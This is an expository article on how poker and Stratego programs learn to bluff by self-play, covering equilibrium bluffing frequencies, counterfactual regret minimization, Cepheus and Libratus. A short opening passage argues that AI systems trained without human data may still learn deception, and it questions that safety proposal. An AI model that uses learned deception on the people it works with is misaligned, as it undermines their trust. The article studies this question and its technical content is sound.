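# Learning to bluff without human data: poker, Stratego and the limits of self-play

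## Why good play with hidden information includes bluffing

Computer programs can beat the best human players at no-limit Texas hold'em poker and at Stratego, a board game in which two players each command 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent cannot see. Libratus (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) defeated four leading professionals at two-player hold'em, and Pluribus (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) won at tables of six. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that its program, Ataraxos, beat the most decorated player in Stratego's history by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws. None of these programs learned from records of human play, and all of them bluff, meaning that they act as if their cards or pieces were stronger or weaker than they are.

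One proposal in AI safety is to train capable systems only on material that reveals little or nothing about people, such as mathematics or simulations, in the hope that they will be poor at deceiving anyone. If a program can learn to bluff from the rules of a game alone, it is unclear how much protection this would give.

### A game with three cards

A game much simpler than poker shows why strong players bluff. One player, the bettor, gets an ace or a queen with equal probability, and only the bettor sees the card. The other player, the caller, always holds a king, and both players know this. The pot starts at 1, half from each player. The bettor can check or bet 1. After a check, both players show their cards and the higher card wins the pot. After a bet, the caller can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet, and then the higher card wins everything. The ace always wins a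 showdown and the queen always loses one, so calling a bet wins only when the bettor is bluffing with the queen.

This is a game of *imperfect information*, in which one player knows something relevant that another does not (here, the bettor's card). Chess and Go are games of perfect information because both players see the whole board. An *information set* is the set of all game states that a player cannot tell apart when it must act. After a bet, the caller's information set contains two states, one where the bettor has an ace and one where the bettor has a queen, and the caller must choose a single response for both. In two-player hold'em, each player starts with two private cards, so the information set at the first decision contains 1,225 states, one for each pair the opponent might hold.

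A *strategy* (or policy) is a rule that gives the probability of each action at each information set. "Bet every ace, and bet a queen half the time" is a complete strategy for the bettor, and "call half the time" is one for the caller. A strategy also specifies how the player would have acted with cards they were not dealt in the current hand.

This is a *two-player zero-sum game*, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. To simplify the arithmetic, we count only what the bettor takes off the table, minus any money added by betting. Half of the pot was the bettor's to begin with, so the bettor breaks even at 0.50 a hand.

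### What an honest player loses

Suppose the bettor never bluffs, betting every ace and checking every queen. A caller who has noticed this folds to every bet, because only an ace can be behind it. The bettor then wins the pot of 1 with aces and nothing with queens, an average of 0.50. But the bettor would have earned the same if the rules had forbidden betting, since the ace wins the pot at the showdown anyway. Facebook (2019), whose researchers worked on Pluribus, gave the same explanation for real poker. If a player never bluffs, opponents know to fold to any big bet.

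Now suppose the bettor also bets half of the queens. In four typical hands, the bettor bets two aces, bluffs with one queen and checks the other, so one bet in three is a bluff. If the caller calls half the time, an ace earns 1 when the caller folds and 2 when the caller calls, for an average of 1.50. A bluff wins 1 when the caller folds and loses 1 when the caller calls, so it averages zero. A checked queen also earns nothing. Aces make up half of all hands, so the bettor averages 0.75 per hand.

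Setting three bluffing strategies against three ways of calling gives the bettor's average winnings:

| Bettor's strategy | Caller always folds | Caller calls half the time | Caller always calls | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluff | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Bluff with half the queens | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Bluff with every queen | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Bluffing with every queen is as bad, in the worst case, as never bluffing. In their account of Libratus, Brown and Sandholm say that any competitive strategy for full-scale poker must include bluffing, but that bluffing all the time would be a bad strategy.

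The extra 0.25 comes entirely from the aces. Against a caller who calls half the time, the bluffs themselves earn nothing, but they make the caller unsure what a bet means, so the aces now win a called bet half the time. A player who judged each bluff only by its own return would wrongly conclude that it could be left out.

If the bettor bluffs with half the queens and the caller calls half the time, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, because every entry in the middle row and the middle column is 0.75. A set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own is called a *Nash equilibrium*. The value of the game to the bettor is 0.75. A strategy's *exploitability* is how much more a best-responding opponent could win against it than against an equilibrium strategy. The honest strategy and the strategy of bluffing with every queen each have an exploitability of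 0.25 a hand.

The honest player also loses in the ordinary sense against an opponent who plays the equilibrium strategy as the bettor and folds to every bet as the caller. If the two swap seats after every hand, the honest player breaks even as the bettor and loses 0.25 of the pot per hand as the caller, an average loss of 0.125 of the pot per hand.

Brown and Sandholm write in the Pluribus paper that a player who uses an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, provided that the rules favour neither side or the players take turns in the better seat. This guarantee does not hold with three or more players. The equilibrium strategy can also earn less than a strategy suited to a particular opponent. Against a caller who never folds, for example, the honest strategy would earn 1.00 and the equilibrium only 0.75. But the equilibrium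 player is safe against opponents who adapt, and gains from the other side's plain mistakes. A bettor who checks an ace against the equilibrium caller, for instance, takes 1 when a bet would have brought 1.50.

*Self-play* is training in which a program learns from games against copies of itself. In the three-card game, it pushes the program towards bluffing without anyone suggesting the idea. If one copy starts as an honest bettor, the other loses money whenever it calls, so training shifts it towards folding. Once it folds more than half the time, betting a queen becomes profitable, and training shifts the first copy towards bluffing. When bluffs exceed a third of all bets, calling becomes profitable. If each copy simply switched to the best reply to the other, the two could repeat this cycle forever, so the learning algorithm has to make them settle.

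### How often to bluff

The one-in-three share was not a lucky guess. It follows from the condition that the caller should have nothing to gain either from calling or from folding. Let the pot be P and the bet B, and let q be the share of bets that are bluffs. A caller who pays B to call wins P + B if the bet is a bluff, and loses B if it is not. Folding earns zero. Calling is worth the same as folding when

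q(P + B) − (1 − q)B = 0, and therefore q = B / (P + 2B).

With a pot P of 1 and a bet B of 1, one third of the bets should be bluffs. If bluffs are rarer than that, the caller does best to fold every time, and the strong hands win only the pot. If they are more common, the caller does best to call every time, and the bluffs lose too much. The same reasoning determines how often the caller should call. If the caller calls with probability c, a bluff earns (1 − c)P − cB on average, which is zero when c = P / (P + B), or one half in this example.

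In good play, larger bets are bluffs more often, because a caller who must risk more to win the same pot needs to catch a bluff more often to break even. A bet of half the pot should be a bluff a quarter of the time, and a bet of twice the pot two fifths of the time. For very large bets, the share approaches one half.

The formula is exact for a single final bet in which the bettor holds either a certain winner or a certain loser. In real poker, most hands are somewhere in between, and a weak hand can improve when more cards are dealt. The logic of indifference still applies, but finding the numbers requires a computation over the whole game.

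### Why a search for the single best move fails

A chess program looks several moves ahead, estimates the value of each position it reaches, and picks the move that leads to the best one. This works because the value of a chess position does not depend on the player's habits. As Facebook noted in its explanation of Pluribus, a good chess move is good however likely a player is to choose it.

The method fails in the three-card game because the value of betting a queen depends on how the caller responds. The bet is worth 1 if the caller always folds, −1 if the caller always calls, and 0 if the caller calls half the time. The caller's response depends in turn on how often the bettor bets queens, which is what the search is meant to determine. Assuming that the caller plays the equilibrium does not help, because betting and checking the queen are then both worth 0. A program that always breaks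 this tie the same way ends up in the top or bottom row of the table, where an observant opponent wins 0.25 a hand from it.

Brown and Sandholm illustrate the fault with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player chooses first and keeps the choice secret. If the searching player assumes that the opponent will pick each option a third of the time, rock, paper and scissors all look equally good, so always playing rock seems as good as any other strategy. But if the opponent switches to paper, the value of rock falls from 0 to −1. They call chess-style search "fundamentally broken" for games of imperfect information, because the values of the positions at the end of the lookahead change with the probabilities that the searching player assigns to its own actions.

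A player who never bluffs earns less with strong hands, because the value of betting one card depends on what the player would have done with a different card. If the bettor never bets queens, a caller who knows this will fold, so betting the ace is worth 1. If the bettor always bets queens, the caller will call, so betting the ace is worth 2. For this reason, Pluribus first computes how it would act with every hand it could have in the situation, balances its actions across them, and only then plays the action for its actual cards.

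Sokota and colleagues state that, under imperfect information, the value of a decision depends both on the strategies players follow afterwards and on those they used, and would have used in other circumstances, before it. The earlier strategies determine how likely each hidden state is. For example, a bet on the last round of a poker hand is stronger evidence of good cards if the player would have folded weak cards earlier than if the player would have kept them. One therefore cannot solve the end of a poker hand on its own, whereas one can solve a chess endgame without knowing the opening.

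Search can still be used in games with hidden information. Libratus, Pluribus and Ataraxos all do extra computation during play, using methods their designers built for such games.

### Von Neumann's poker

The analysis of bluffing is as old as game theory. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, trace it to a 1938 book by the French mathematician Émile Borel and to section 19 of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, noted a common belief that bluffing and other psychological aspects of poker put it beyond the reach of mathematics. He replied that poker evidently falls within the general theory of games.

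In von Neumann's model, each player receives a number between 0 and 1 as a hand, and the higher number wins. The first player may bet or check, and the second may call or fold. According to Norman's *Bluffing as a mixed strategy*, in equilibrium the first player bets with high hands, checks with middling ones, and bluffs by betting with low ones, while the second player calls with a sufficiently high hand.

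The best hands to bluff with are the worst ones, because they have almost no chance of winning at the showdown, while a middling hand has a fair chance if the player checks. Suppose the pot and the bet are both 1, hands are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the second player calls with hands above c. A bluff wins 1 with probability c and loses 1 otherwise, so it earns 2c − 1 on average, however bad the hand is. Checking with a hand x wins the pot with probability x, so it earns x on average. The first player therefore does better by bluffing with hands below 2c − 1. Betting for value is better than checking when more than half of the hands that would call are worse, which is true of hands above (1 + c)/2. As before, a third of the bets must be bluffs, which gives c = 5/9. The first player then bets the top two ninths of hands and the bottom ninth, and checks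 the rest.

In von Neumann's equilibrium, the first player's hand fully determines what the player does, which game theorists call a pure strategy. The bettor in the three-card game had to randomize because there was only one losing card. The two cases look the same to the opponent, since one bet in three is a bluff in both. Norman has since shown that von Neumann's equilibrium ceases to exist once the first player can choose among many bet sizes. Bluffing is still necessary in Norman's alternative solution, but the player bluffs at random with low hands.

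Von Neumann thought that bluffing extended beyond cards. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) quotes him as saying that "real life consists of bluffing, of little tactics of deception", and of wondering what the other person expects one to do. The remark links bluffing with deception, but whether a program that bluffs is deceiving anyone is a separate question. His poker model contains no psychology and assumes only that each player prefers more money to less and responds accordingly.

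### What "without human data" means

*Human data* here means records of people's play or language that developers use to train a system. The poker and Stratego programs largely did without them. Brown and Sandholm computed the core of Pluribus's strategy by self-play, with no data from human games or earlier programs. Sokota and colleagues used no fixed training dataset for Ataraxos, because copies of the program generated all of its training games as they learned. DeepNash, the Stratego program of Perolat and colleagues, matched human experts but did not surpass them, and it used no human demonstrations.

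Libratus is a slightly less clear example of learning without human data. Brown and Sandholm say that its techniques use neither human data nor expert knowledge of poker, but they chose most of the bet sizes it considered by looking at what earlier poker programs commonly bet. During the match against the professionals, Libratus also recorded the bet sizes its opponents favoured each day and computed responses to some of them overnight. It used game theory to compute these responses and did not imitate anyone, but its opponents' bets guided which sizes it analysed. The claim is therefore strictly true of Libratus at the start of the match, but only loosely true by the end.

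A program that learns "without human data" still depends on people in other ways. People supplied the rules, which for competitive Stratego include limits on endless chasing. They also decided how to present the game to the program. DeepNash does not have to remember that a piece once moved several squares in a turn and must therefore be a Scout, because its input already contains that deduction. The deduction follows from the rules, but another addition to DeepNash relies on knowledge of how sensible players behave. During play, the program assumes, for example, that a Spy would have attacked a known Marshal if it had the chance, so it rules out that a piece which held back is a Spy. Perolat and colleagues observed that this addition helped DeepNash avoid some kinds of inconsistent bluffing.

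People also tested the programs. Vincent de Boer, a three-time Stratego world champion and a co-author of the DeepNash paper, played successive versions and pointed out weaknesses, which the team then worked to remove. The Pluribus and Ataraxos teams thank people who played against their programs during development. Such advice can improve a program's bluffing without adding human games to its training data, so a program trained without human data may still have had human help.

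## Computing a bluffing strategy from the rules alone

In the three-card game, two copies of a program that always switched to the best reply to each other could cycle forever. An algorithm called *counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR) makes them settle by adjusting each strategy based on all earlier rounds, not just the last one, and then averaging all the strategies it has tried. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced the algorithm and tested it on poker. CFR needs no examples of good play, only the rules: who acts when, what each player can see, and what each ending pays.

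### Playing in proportion to regret

The *regret* for an action is how much better it would have done over past rounds than the strategy the player used. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, explain the idea with rock-paper-scissors at a dollar a game. A player who throws rock against paper loses a dollar. Paper would have drawn, so its regret is 1, and scissors would have won a dollar, so its regret is 2. Under *regret matching*, the player picks the next throw with probabilities proportional to the regrets, which gives paper one third, scissors two thirds and rock zero. If the player then throws scissors against rock, the regret for rock rises by 1 and the regret for paper by 2. The totals are now 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, so the next probabilities are one sixth, one half and one third.

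Regrets can also be negative, when an action would have done worse than the strategy. Regret matching ignores those. If R(a) is the total regret for action a, and R⁺(a) is R(a) when that is positive and zero otherwise, then

probability of a = R⁺(a) / ΣR⁺(b),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. If no action has positive regret, the player chooses among them all with equal probability.

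Under this rule, total regret grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) credits the mathematician David Blackwell with the proof.

### One table for each decision

In principle, a program could apply regret matching to whole strategies, with one regret for each complete plan of play. But the number of plans grows very quickly with the size of the game. Kuhn counted 27 plans for one player and 64 for the other in his simplified poker. Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and two betting rounds, has more than 10⁸⁶, according to *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017). CFR avoids this problem by keeping a separate regret for each action at each information set,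 and Leduc hold'em has only 288 information sets.

The difficulty is to define regret for a single decision in the middle of a game. Let I be an information set where the player must act. In round t, uₜ(I, a) is the player's expected payoff from taking action a there, if everyone otherwise follows their current strategies, and uₜ(I) is the expected payoff from following the current strategy at I as well. Both are averages over the hidden states in I, weighted by how likely each one is. The *counterfactual regret* for a is then

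R(I, a) = Σₜ πₜ(I) × [uₜ(I, a) − uₜ(I)].

The weight πₜ(I) is the probability that chance and the opponent would lead the game to I if the player did everything it could to get there. This is why the regret is called counterfactual. If the weight included the player's own probability of reaching I, a player who currently avoids a situation would never learn how to handle it or find out that avoiding it was a mistake. The weight includes the opponent's probability because a mistake in a situation the opponent rarely allows has little effect on the player's expected payoff.

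The whole procedure is short:

1. Give every action at every information set the same probability.
2. Work through the game and compute the value of each action at each information set under the current strategies.
3. Subtract the value of the current strategy there, multiply by πₜ(I), and add the result to the running regret for that action.
4. Set the new strategy at each information set by regret matching.
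5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end return the average of the strategies from all rounds.

The average weights each round's strategy at an information set by the probability that the player's own choices in that round would lead there.

### Kuhn poker, round by round

In Kuhn's game, the procedure finds a bluff. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put 1 into the pot and take one card. The first player checks or bets 1. After a bet, the second player folds or calls. After a check, the second player checks or bets 1. If the second player bets, the first player folds or calls. If neither player folds, the higher card wins at showdown. Both players have a hidden card and can bluff, unlike the caller in the earlier three-card game. The game has 12 information sets, six for each player.

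In round one, everyone acts at random. Suppose the first player holds the jack, which can never win a showdown. If it bets, the opponent folds half the time, for a gain of 1, and calls half the time, for a loss of 2, so the bet is worth −0.50 on average. If it checks, the opponent checks half the time and the jack loses 1. The other half of the time the opponent bets, and the first player, still acting at random, loses 1 by folding or 2 by calling, which averages −1.50. Checking is therefore worth −1.25. The same arithmetic for the other cards gives:

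| First player's card | Value of betting | Value of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | −0.50 | −1.25 |
| Queen | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| King | 1.50 | 0.75 |

With the jack, the random strategy is worth the mean of the two values, −0.875, so the regret is +0.375 for betting and −0.375 for checking. Strictly, both should be multiplied by one third, the probability of receiving the jack, but that factor is the same in every round and cancels out. Only betting has positive regret, so in round two the first player bluffs with every jack. The bluff looks good because a random opponent folds far too often, even with the king.

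The second player has also been learning. In round two it folds the jack to a bet but always calls with the queen or king, so a bluff with the jack now loses 2 every time. Checking would have lost only 1, because the first player has learned to fold a jack if it checks and then faces a bet. The regret for checking rises by 1 to 0.625, while the regret for betting stays at 0.375. In round three the first player therefore bets the jack with probability 0.375. The second player still calls those bets, and the regret for betting falls to −0.25. From round four the first player checks every jack.

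| Round | Probability of betting the jack | Average so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.469 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.313 |

The average has fallen below one third, but the two strategies are still far from equilibrium. Over the same six rounds, the second player has called with the queen far too often, 92 per cent of the time on average. The first player now never bets the jack, so when the second player holds the queen and faces a bet, the first player must have the king. Calling loses 2 and folding loses 1, so the regret for folding climbs until the second player begins to fold queens.

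Bluffing then becomes worthwhile again. If the second player calls with the queen with probability c, a bluff earns 1 − 3c on average against the queen and always loses 2 against the king. When c is below one third, the average of these two results is better than the certain loss of 1 from checking and folding. The first player starts bluffing again, the second player starts to call more, and the cycle repeats. But each new round is a smaller part of the record, so the averages change less and less and approach the game's equilibria.

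### What the averages approach

Kuhn found all of these equilibria. The second player has only one equilibrium strategy. The first player has a whole family of them, one for each number α between 0 and 1/3, where α is the probability of betting the jack:

| Decision | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player bets at the start | α | 0 | 3α |
| First player calls after checking | 0 | α + 1/3 | 1 |
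| Second player bets after a check | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Second player calls a bet | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

With a pot of 2 and a bet of 1, the formula from the earlier game, B / (P + 2B), shows that a quarter of the first player's bets should be bluffs. The player must therefore bet the king three times as often as the jack. Since the player can bet the king at most every time, α, the probability of betting the jack, cannot exceed one third.

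The value of the game to the first player is −1/18 for every α. This is easiest to verify with α = 0, where the first player always checks. The first player then loses 1 with the jack, wins 7/6 on average with the king, and loses 1/3 on average with the queen, which averages to −1/18 over the three cards. The king wins more than 1 because the first player calls when the second player bluffs with the jack. Kuhn attributed the first player's loss to having to act first.

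With α = 0 the first player never bets a weak hand, but its play is still deceptive because it never opens with a bet on the king either, and so represents its best card as a weaker one. Kuhn called this "underbidding" and noted that it appears alongside bluffing in the solutions. The second player has to bluff, betting the jack a third of the time after a check.

The amount of bluffing also depends on the stakes, as Kuhn showed by solving the game for other ratios of bet to ante. When the bet is larger than the ante but less than twice as large, the first player never bets the jack, though the second player still does. When the bet is exactly twice the ante, neither player bets it. A player bluffing with the jack faces the king half the time and is then always called, so a large bet risks too much. CFR has no separate instruction to bluff, and at those stakes it would lead to strategies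 that do not bet the jack.

### Why low regret leads to equilibrium

Two facts together explain why the averages settle. Zinkevich and colleagues proved the first, that a player's regret for the whole game is never more than the sum of its positive regrets at the separate information sets. So if regret matching keeps each of these small, no complete plan of play would have done much better than what the player did, although the algorithm never looked at complete plans. Their bound on the average regret per round is

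Δ × N × √A / √T,

where Δ is the gap between the best and worst payoff, N the number of the player's information sets, A the largest number of actions at any of them, and T the number of rounds. In Kuhn poker these are 4, 6 and 2, so a million rounds guarantee an average regret of at most 0.034 chips. Halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many rounds.

The other fact, which was already well known, is that if both players in a zero-sum game have low average regret, their average strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the first player has won v per round on average, and each player's average regret is at most ε. Playing against the second player's average strategy is the same, in expectation, as playing against each of its past strategies in turn. Since the first player's regret is at most ε, no fixed strategy could have earned it more than v + ε against that average.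 The second player has won −v per round, because the game is zero-sum, and no fixed strategy could have earned it more than −v + ε against the first player's average strategy. The first player's average strategy therefore earns at least v − ε against any opponent. If both players use their average strategies, the first player can gain at most 2ε by switching to another, and the same holds for the second player.

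The proof applies only to the average strategies, not to those of the final round. Neller and Lanctot call this the most often misunderstood point about CFR. In round two of the Kuhn example, the first player's current strategy is to bet every hand. An opponent who knew this could win an average of 1/3 of a chip per hand by folding the jack and calling with the queen or king, compared with 1/18 if both players played optimally.

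### Making it fast enough for poker

The simplest form of CFR visits every state of the game in every round. Zinkevich and colleagues instead sampled one sequence of cards for both players in each round and updated only the decisions that could arise with it. Their simplified version of limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, had 1.65 trillion states, but a round visited only 18,496 of them. After 200 million rounds, the program had a fairly accurate solution, even though it had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average. Sampling makes each round noisier, so more rounds are necessary, but each takes so much less computation that the total still falls. According to *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*, Libratus and Pluribus also used variations of sampled CFR to compute strategies before their matches.

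Another improvement, CFR⁺, addresses a weakness visible in the Kuhn example. After round five, the first player's regret for betting the jack was −2.25 and falling by 1 per round. When bluffing becomes profitable again, the player still won't bet a jack until that regret rises above zero. CFR⁺ resets negative regrets to zero after each round, so the player can return to an action as soon as it becomes useful. It also updates the players in turn, visits the whole game without sampling, and gives round t in the average t times the weight of round one. Later "discounted" variants also shrink the regrets left over from early rounds.

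The proven guarantee for CFR⁺ is of the same order as for CFR, but Tammelin and colleagues found CFR⁺ far faster in practice. On random games in which each player picks one of 1,000 options, CFR took 510 rounds to reduce exploitability to 0.001, and CFR⁺ took 83. CFR did not reach 0.0001 in 10,000 rounds, while CFR⁺ needed 331. The current strategy of CFR⁺ also approached equilibrium in their poker experiments, often faster than the average strategy did, though they had no proof that it always would.

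### Memory, and games for more than two

CFR stores numbers for every action at every information set, and large games have too many information sets for this. Two-player limit hold'em has about 3.19 × 10¹⁴. Researchers usually solved a smaller game instead. Zinkevich and colleagues sorted hands into ten groups in each betting round, according to their chances of winning, and treated all the hands in a group alike. This left 57 million information sets, and the solution to this smaller game was exploitable by only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand.

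But that figure holds only for an opponent confined to the simplified game. Once exploitability could be measured in the full game, Bowling and colleagues put it at 298 thousandths of a big blind per hand for the University of Alberta's 2007 competition program, which also used a variant of CFR. (In limit hold'em, a small bet and a big blind are the same amount.) By comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths. Some simplifications also discard information from earlier in the hand. *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012) points out that low regret at each decision may then no longer guarantee low regret for the whole game.

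In *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Brown, Lerer and colleagues replaced the table with neural networks that approximate how CFR would behave in the full game. With this method, called Deep CFR, nobody has to group the hands in advance. Choosing those groups usually takes knowledge of the particular game, and a good grouping depends on the equilibrium the program is trying to find. They report strong play in large poker games. The approximation saves memory but introduces errors that a complete table does not have. DeepNash, the Stratego program, also uses a neural network but learns by a method other than CFR.

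The guarantee is lost when a game has three or more players, or when one player's gain is not the other's loss, and more memory does not restore it. The proof relied on the second player winning exactly what the first one lost. Without that, low regret leads only to a form of *correlated equilibrium*, in which players may coordinate their actions as if they were following a shared signal. Neller and Lanctot give the example of a couple who want to spend the evening together, though one prefers a film and the other football. If both follow the same coin toss, neither gains by deviating. But averaging each person's choices separately loses the coordination. Each then picks the film half the time, independently of the other, so they often end up apart, and the one who prefers films would do better to choose the film every time.

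Adding a third player and a fourth card to Kuhn poker changes the game considerably. *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that working out equilibria by hand is not trivial even for this tiny game, although an infinite family of them is known. Within that family, the second player can shift winnings from one opponent to the other without changing its own result. An opponent can therefore follow its equilibrium strategy and still lose more because of how the second player chooses to play. CFR can still produce strong strategies for multiplayer games, as it did for Pluribus in six-player poker, but their strength has to be tested in play.

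### Cepheus

The guarantee does apply to two-player limit hold'em, and in January 2015 Bowling and colleagues announced that they had essentially solved the game. Their program, Cepheus, used CFR⁺ on the full game, grouping only hands that differ by nothing more than a swap of suits. This left 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets, about a thousand times more than in any imperfect-information game solved before. The regrets and strategies would have filled 262 terabytes, but the team rounded and compressed them to about 11 terabytes and spread them over the disks of a computer cluster. The calculation ran for 1,579 rounds on 4,800 processors and took 68 days. The team kept the current strategy because the average was more exploitable.

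The compression used some knowledge of poker, sorting hands by strength so that neighbouring entries in the table would be similar and take less space. That knowledge was about the cards rather than how people play them, and the method used no records of human games.

Cepheus is exploitable by 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Bowling and colleagues count this as solved because a lifetime of play is too short to tell Cepheus from an exact equilibrium with 95 per cent confidence. Someone who played the perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. With an edge of one thousandth of a big blind per hand, that player would still end up behind about one time in 20 through the luck of the cards. Computing the strategy also confirmed the common belief among players that the dealer has the advantage, and put it at between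 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

Cepheus's strategy only partly agrees with expert opinion. As the dealer, it almost never opens by just calling, which most experts also advise against. But it hardly ever makes the last permitted raise in the first betting round, even with a pair of aces, while some strong human players do so with many hands. As the non-dealer, it plays more hands than most people would. Bowling and colleagues caution that other equilibrium strategies may differ.

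Matches against Cepheus were a poor guide to how exploitable older programs were. The University of Alberta's 2009 program lost 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand to Cepheus, less than the 2008 version did. Against an opponent who knew its strategy and replied perfectly, it would have lost 441 thousandths per hand, compared with 267 for the 2008 version.

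## Beating professionals at no-limit poker: Libratus and Pluribus

Limit hold'em was small enough for Cepheus to store a strategy for every decision. No-limit hold'em, in which a player can bet any amount up to all of their chips, is far too large for that. In the two-player ("heads-up") version that researchers use to compare programs, each player starts every hand with $20,000 in chips and bets in whole dollars. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) puts the number of decision points in this version at 10¹⁶¹, too many to go through even once, compared with about 10¹³ in the limit game. Brown and Sandholm's program, Libratus, computes a rough strategy for the whole game in advance and works out the details of each hand during play.

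A hand of hold'em has up to four betting rounds. Each player receives two private cards before the first round. The dealer puts three shared cards face up before the second, a fourth before the third and a fifth before the last. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that open the hand.

### A smaller game to solve first

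An *abstraction* is a simplified game that keeps as much of the original's strategy as possible. Libratus's abstraction leaves out most bet sizes, since players should respond to a $101 bet in almost the same way as to a $100 bet. Most of the sizes it keeps are simple fractions or multiples of the pot, and an optimization algorithm chose some of those used early in a hand. The abstraction keeps every hand separate in the first two rounds, but in the last two it groups similar hands and treats each group as one hand. It sorts 55 million combinations of cards into 2.5 million groups in the third round, and 2.4 billion into 1.25 million groups in the fourth, where each group holds about 1,900 combinations on average. A king-high flush and a queen-high flush might end up in the same group, although the difference between them can matter at the highest level of play.

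Brown and Sandholm call the strategy for the simplified game the *blueprint*. Libratus computed it with the sampled form of CFR, playing against itself. In each practice hand, one copy tried every action open to it and updated its regrets, while the other copy's actions came at random from its current strategy. The copies then swapped roles. In the second half of the computation, Libratus spent less time on actions that had done badly. Once an action's regret R fell below a negative threshold C, the program explored it with probability

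K / (K + C − R),

where K is a positive constant. An action with a regret K below the threshold thus gets explored half the time, and one with a still lower regret less often, down to a fixed minimum. This made the computation three times faster. It also improved the strategy. The hands in a group pull their shared strategy in different directions, and skipping bad actions reduces the influence of hands that a good player would already have folded. Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, put the computation behind Libratus at more than 15 million core-hours, or about 1,700 years on a single processor core.

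The blueprint alone was no better than existing programs. It lost by 8 mbb per hand, with a margin of error of 15, to Baby Tartanian8, the team's previous program and the winner of the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The computation Libratus did during play made it stronger.

### Re-solving the rest of a hand

Libratus mostly follows the blueprint in the first two rounds. When it reaches the third round, or sooner if no further bets are possible, it builds a more detailed model of the rest of the hand and solves it with a form of CFR⁺. This model treats every combination of cards separately. The rest of the hand is a *subgame*, meaning everything that can still happen given the bets and shared cards both players have seen. In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) stress that one cannot solve a subgame in isolation.

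The three-card game described earlier shows how a caller can start with a correct blueprint, make no arithmetic mistakes and still end up with a worse strategy. In the blueprint, the bettor bluffs with half the queens and the caller calls half the time. Suppose the bettor bets, and the caller works out a new response, assuming that the bettor followed the blueprint. One bet in three is then a bluff, so calling and folding are both worth zero, and always folding looks as good as any other response. But a bettor who discovers that the caller always folds can bet every queen and earn 1.00 a hand instead of 0.75.

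Brown and Sandholm call this method *unsafe* subgame solving. Their *safe* alternative drops the assumption that the opponent followed the blueprint. For each hand the opponent might hold, Libratus uses the blueprint to estimate the hand's value at this point. It then solves a modified game in which the opponent receives a random hand and can either take its estimated value and stop, or play on.

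In the three-card game, an ace is worth 1.50 after a bet and a queen is worth 0. If the caller calls with probability c, the bettor earns 1 + c by playing on with an ace and 1 − 2c with a queen. Playing on therefore earns more than 1.50 with an ace if c is above one half, and more than 0 with a queen if c is below one half. The caller can prevent both gains only by calling exactly half the time, and so arrives back at the right strategy.

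In real poker, Libratus can usually improve on the blueprint because the new calculation separates hands that the blueprint grouped together. For each of the opponent's hands, Libratus takes the blueprint's estimate of the hand's value to the opponent and subtracts what the opponent could earn by playing on. It looks for the strategy that maximizes the smallest of these margins. Brown and Sandholm prove that if every estimate is within Δ of the opponent's true value against the best strategy Libratus could adopt in the subgames, the result is at most 2Δ more exploitable than that best strategy.

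They tested the methods on smaller versions of poker, where they could calculate exploitability exactly. All figures are in mbb per hand:

| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe solving | 5.51 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe solving | 22.6 | 9.84 | 72.6 |

Unsafe solving gave the best result in one of three games, but in another it made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable as the blueprint. Safe solving helped in all three. Researchers had known safe methods for three years but avoided them because they did worse than unsafe solving in matches between programs. Those earlier methods were too cautious. For example, they protected against an opponent holding a seven and a two of different suits late in a hand, although a sensible player folds those cards at once. Libratus allows such hands to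 gain a little, as long as playing them that far remains a mistake. The safety guarantee does not cover all of its play, because it still uses unsafe solving once per hand, when it first reaches the third round. Unsafe solving works well there in practice and needs less stored information.

Re-solving also deals with unexpected bets. Earlier programs rounded an opponent's bet to the nearest size in the abstraction, which is reasonable for $101 but not for $150 if the abstraction contains only $100 and $200. In the later rounds, whenever an opponent made a bet outside the abstraction, Libratus added it to the subgame and solved the subgame again. In one small game, this *nested* solving reduced exploitability from 1,465 mbb per hand to 119. Libratus also varied its own bet sizes randomly by up to 8 per cent from hand to hand, so that opponents had to keep adjusting. With all of these techniques,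 it beat Baby Tartanian8 by 63 mbb per hand, with a margin of error of 28.

### Repairs overnight

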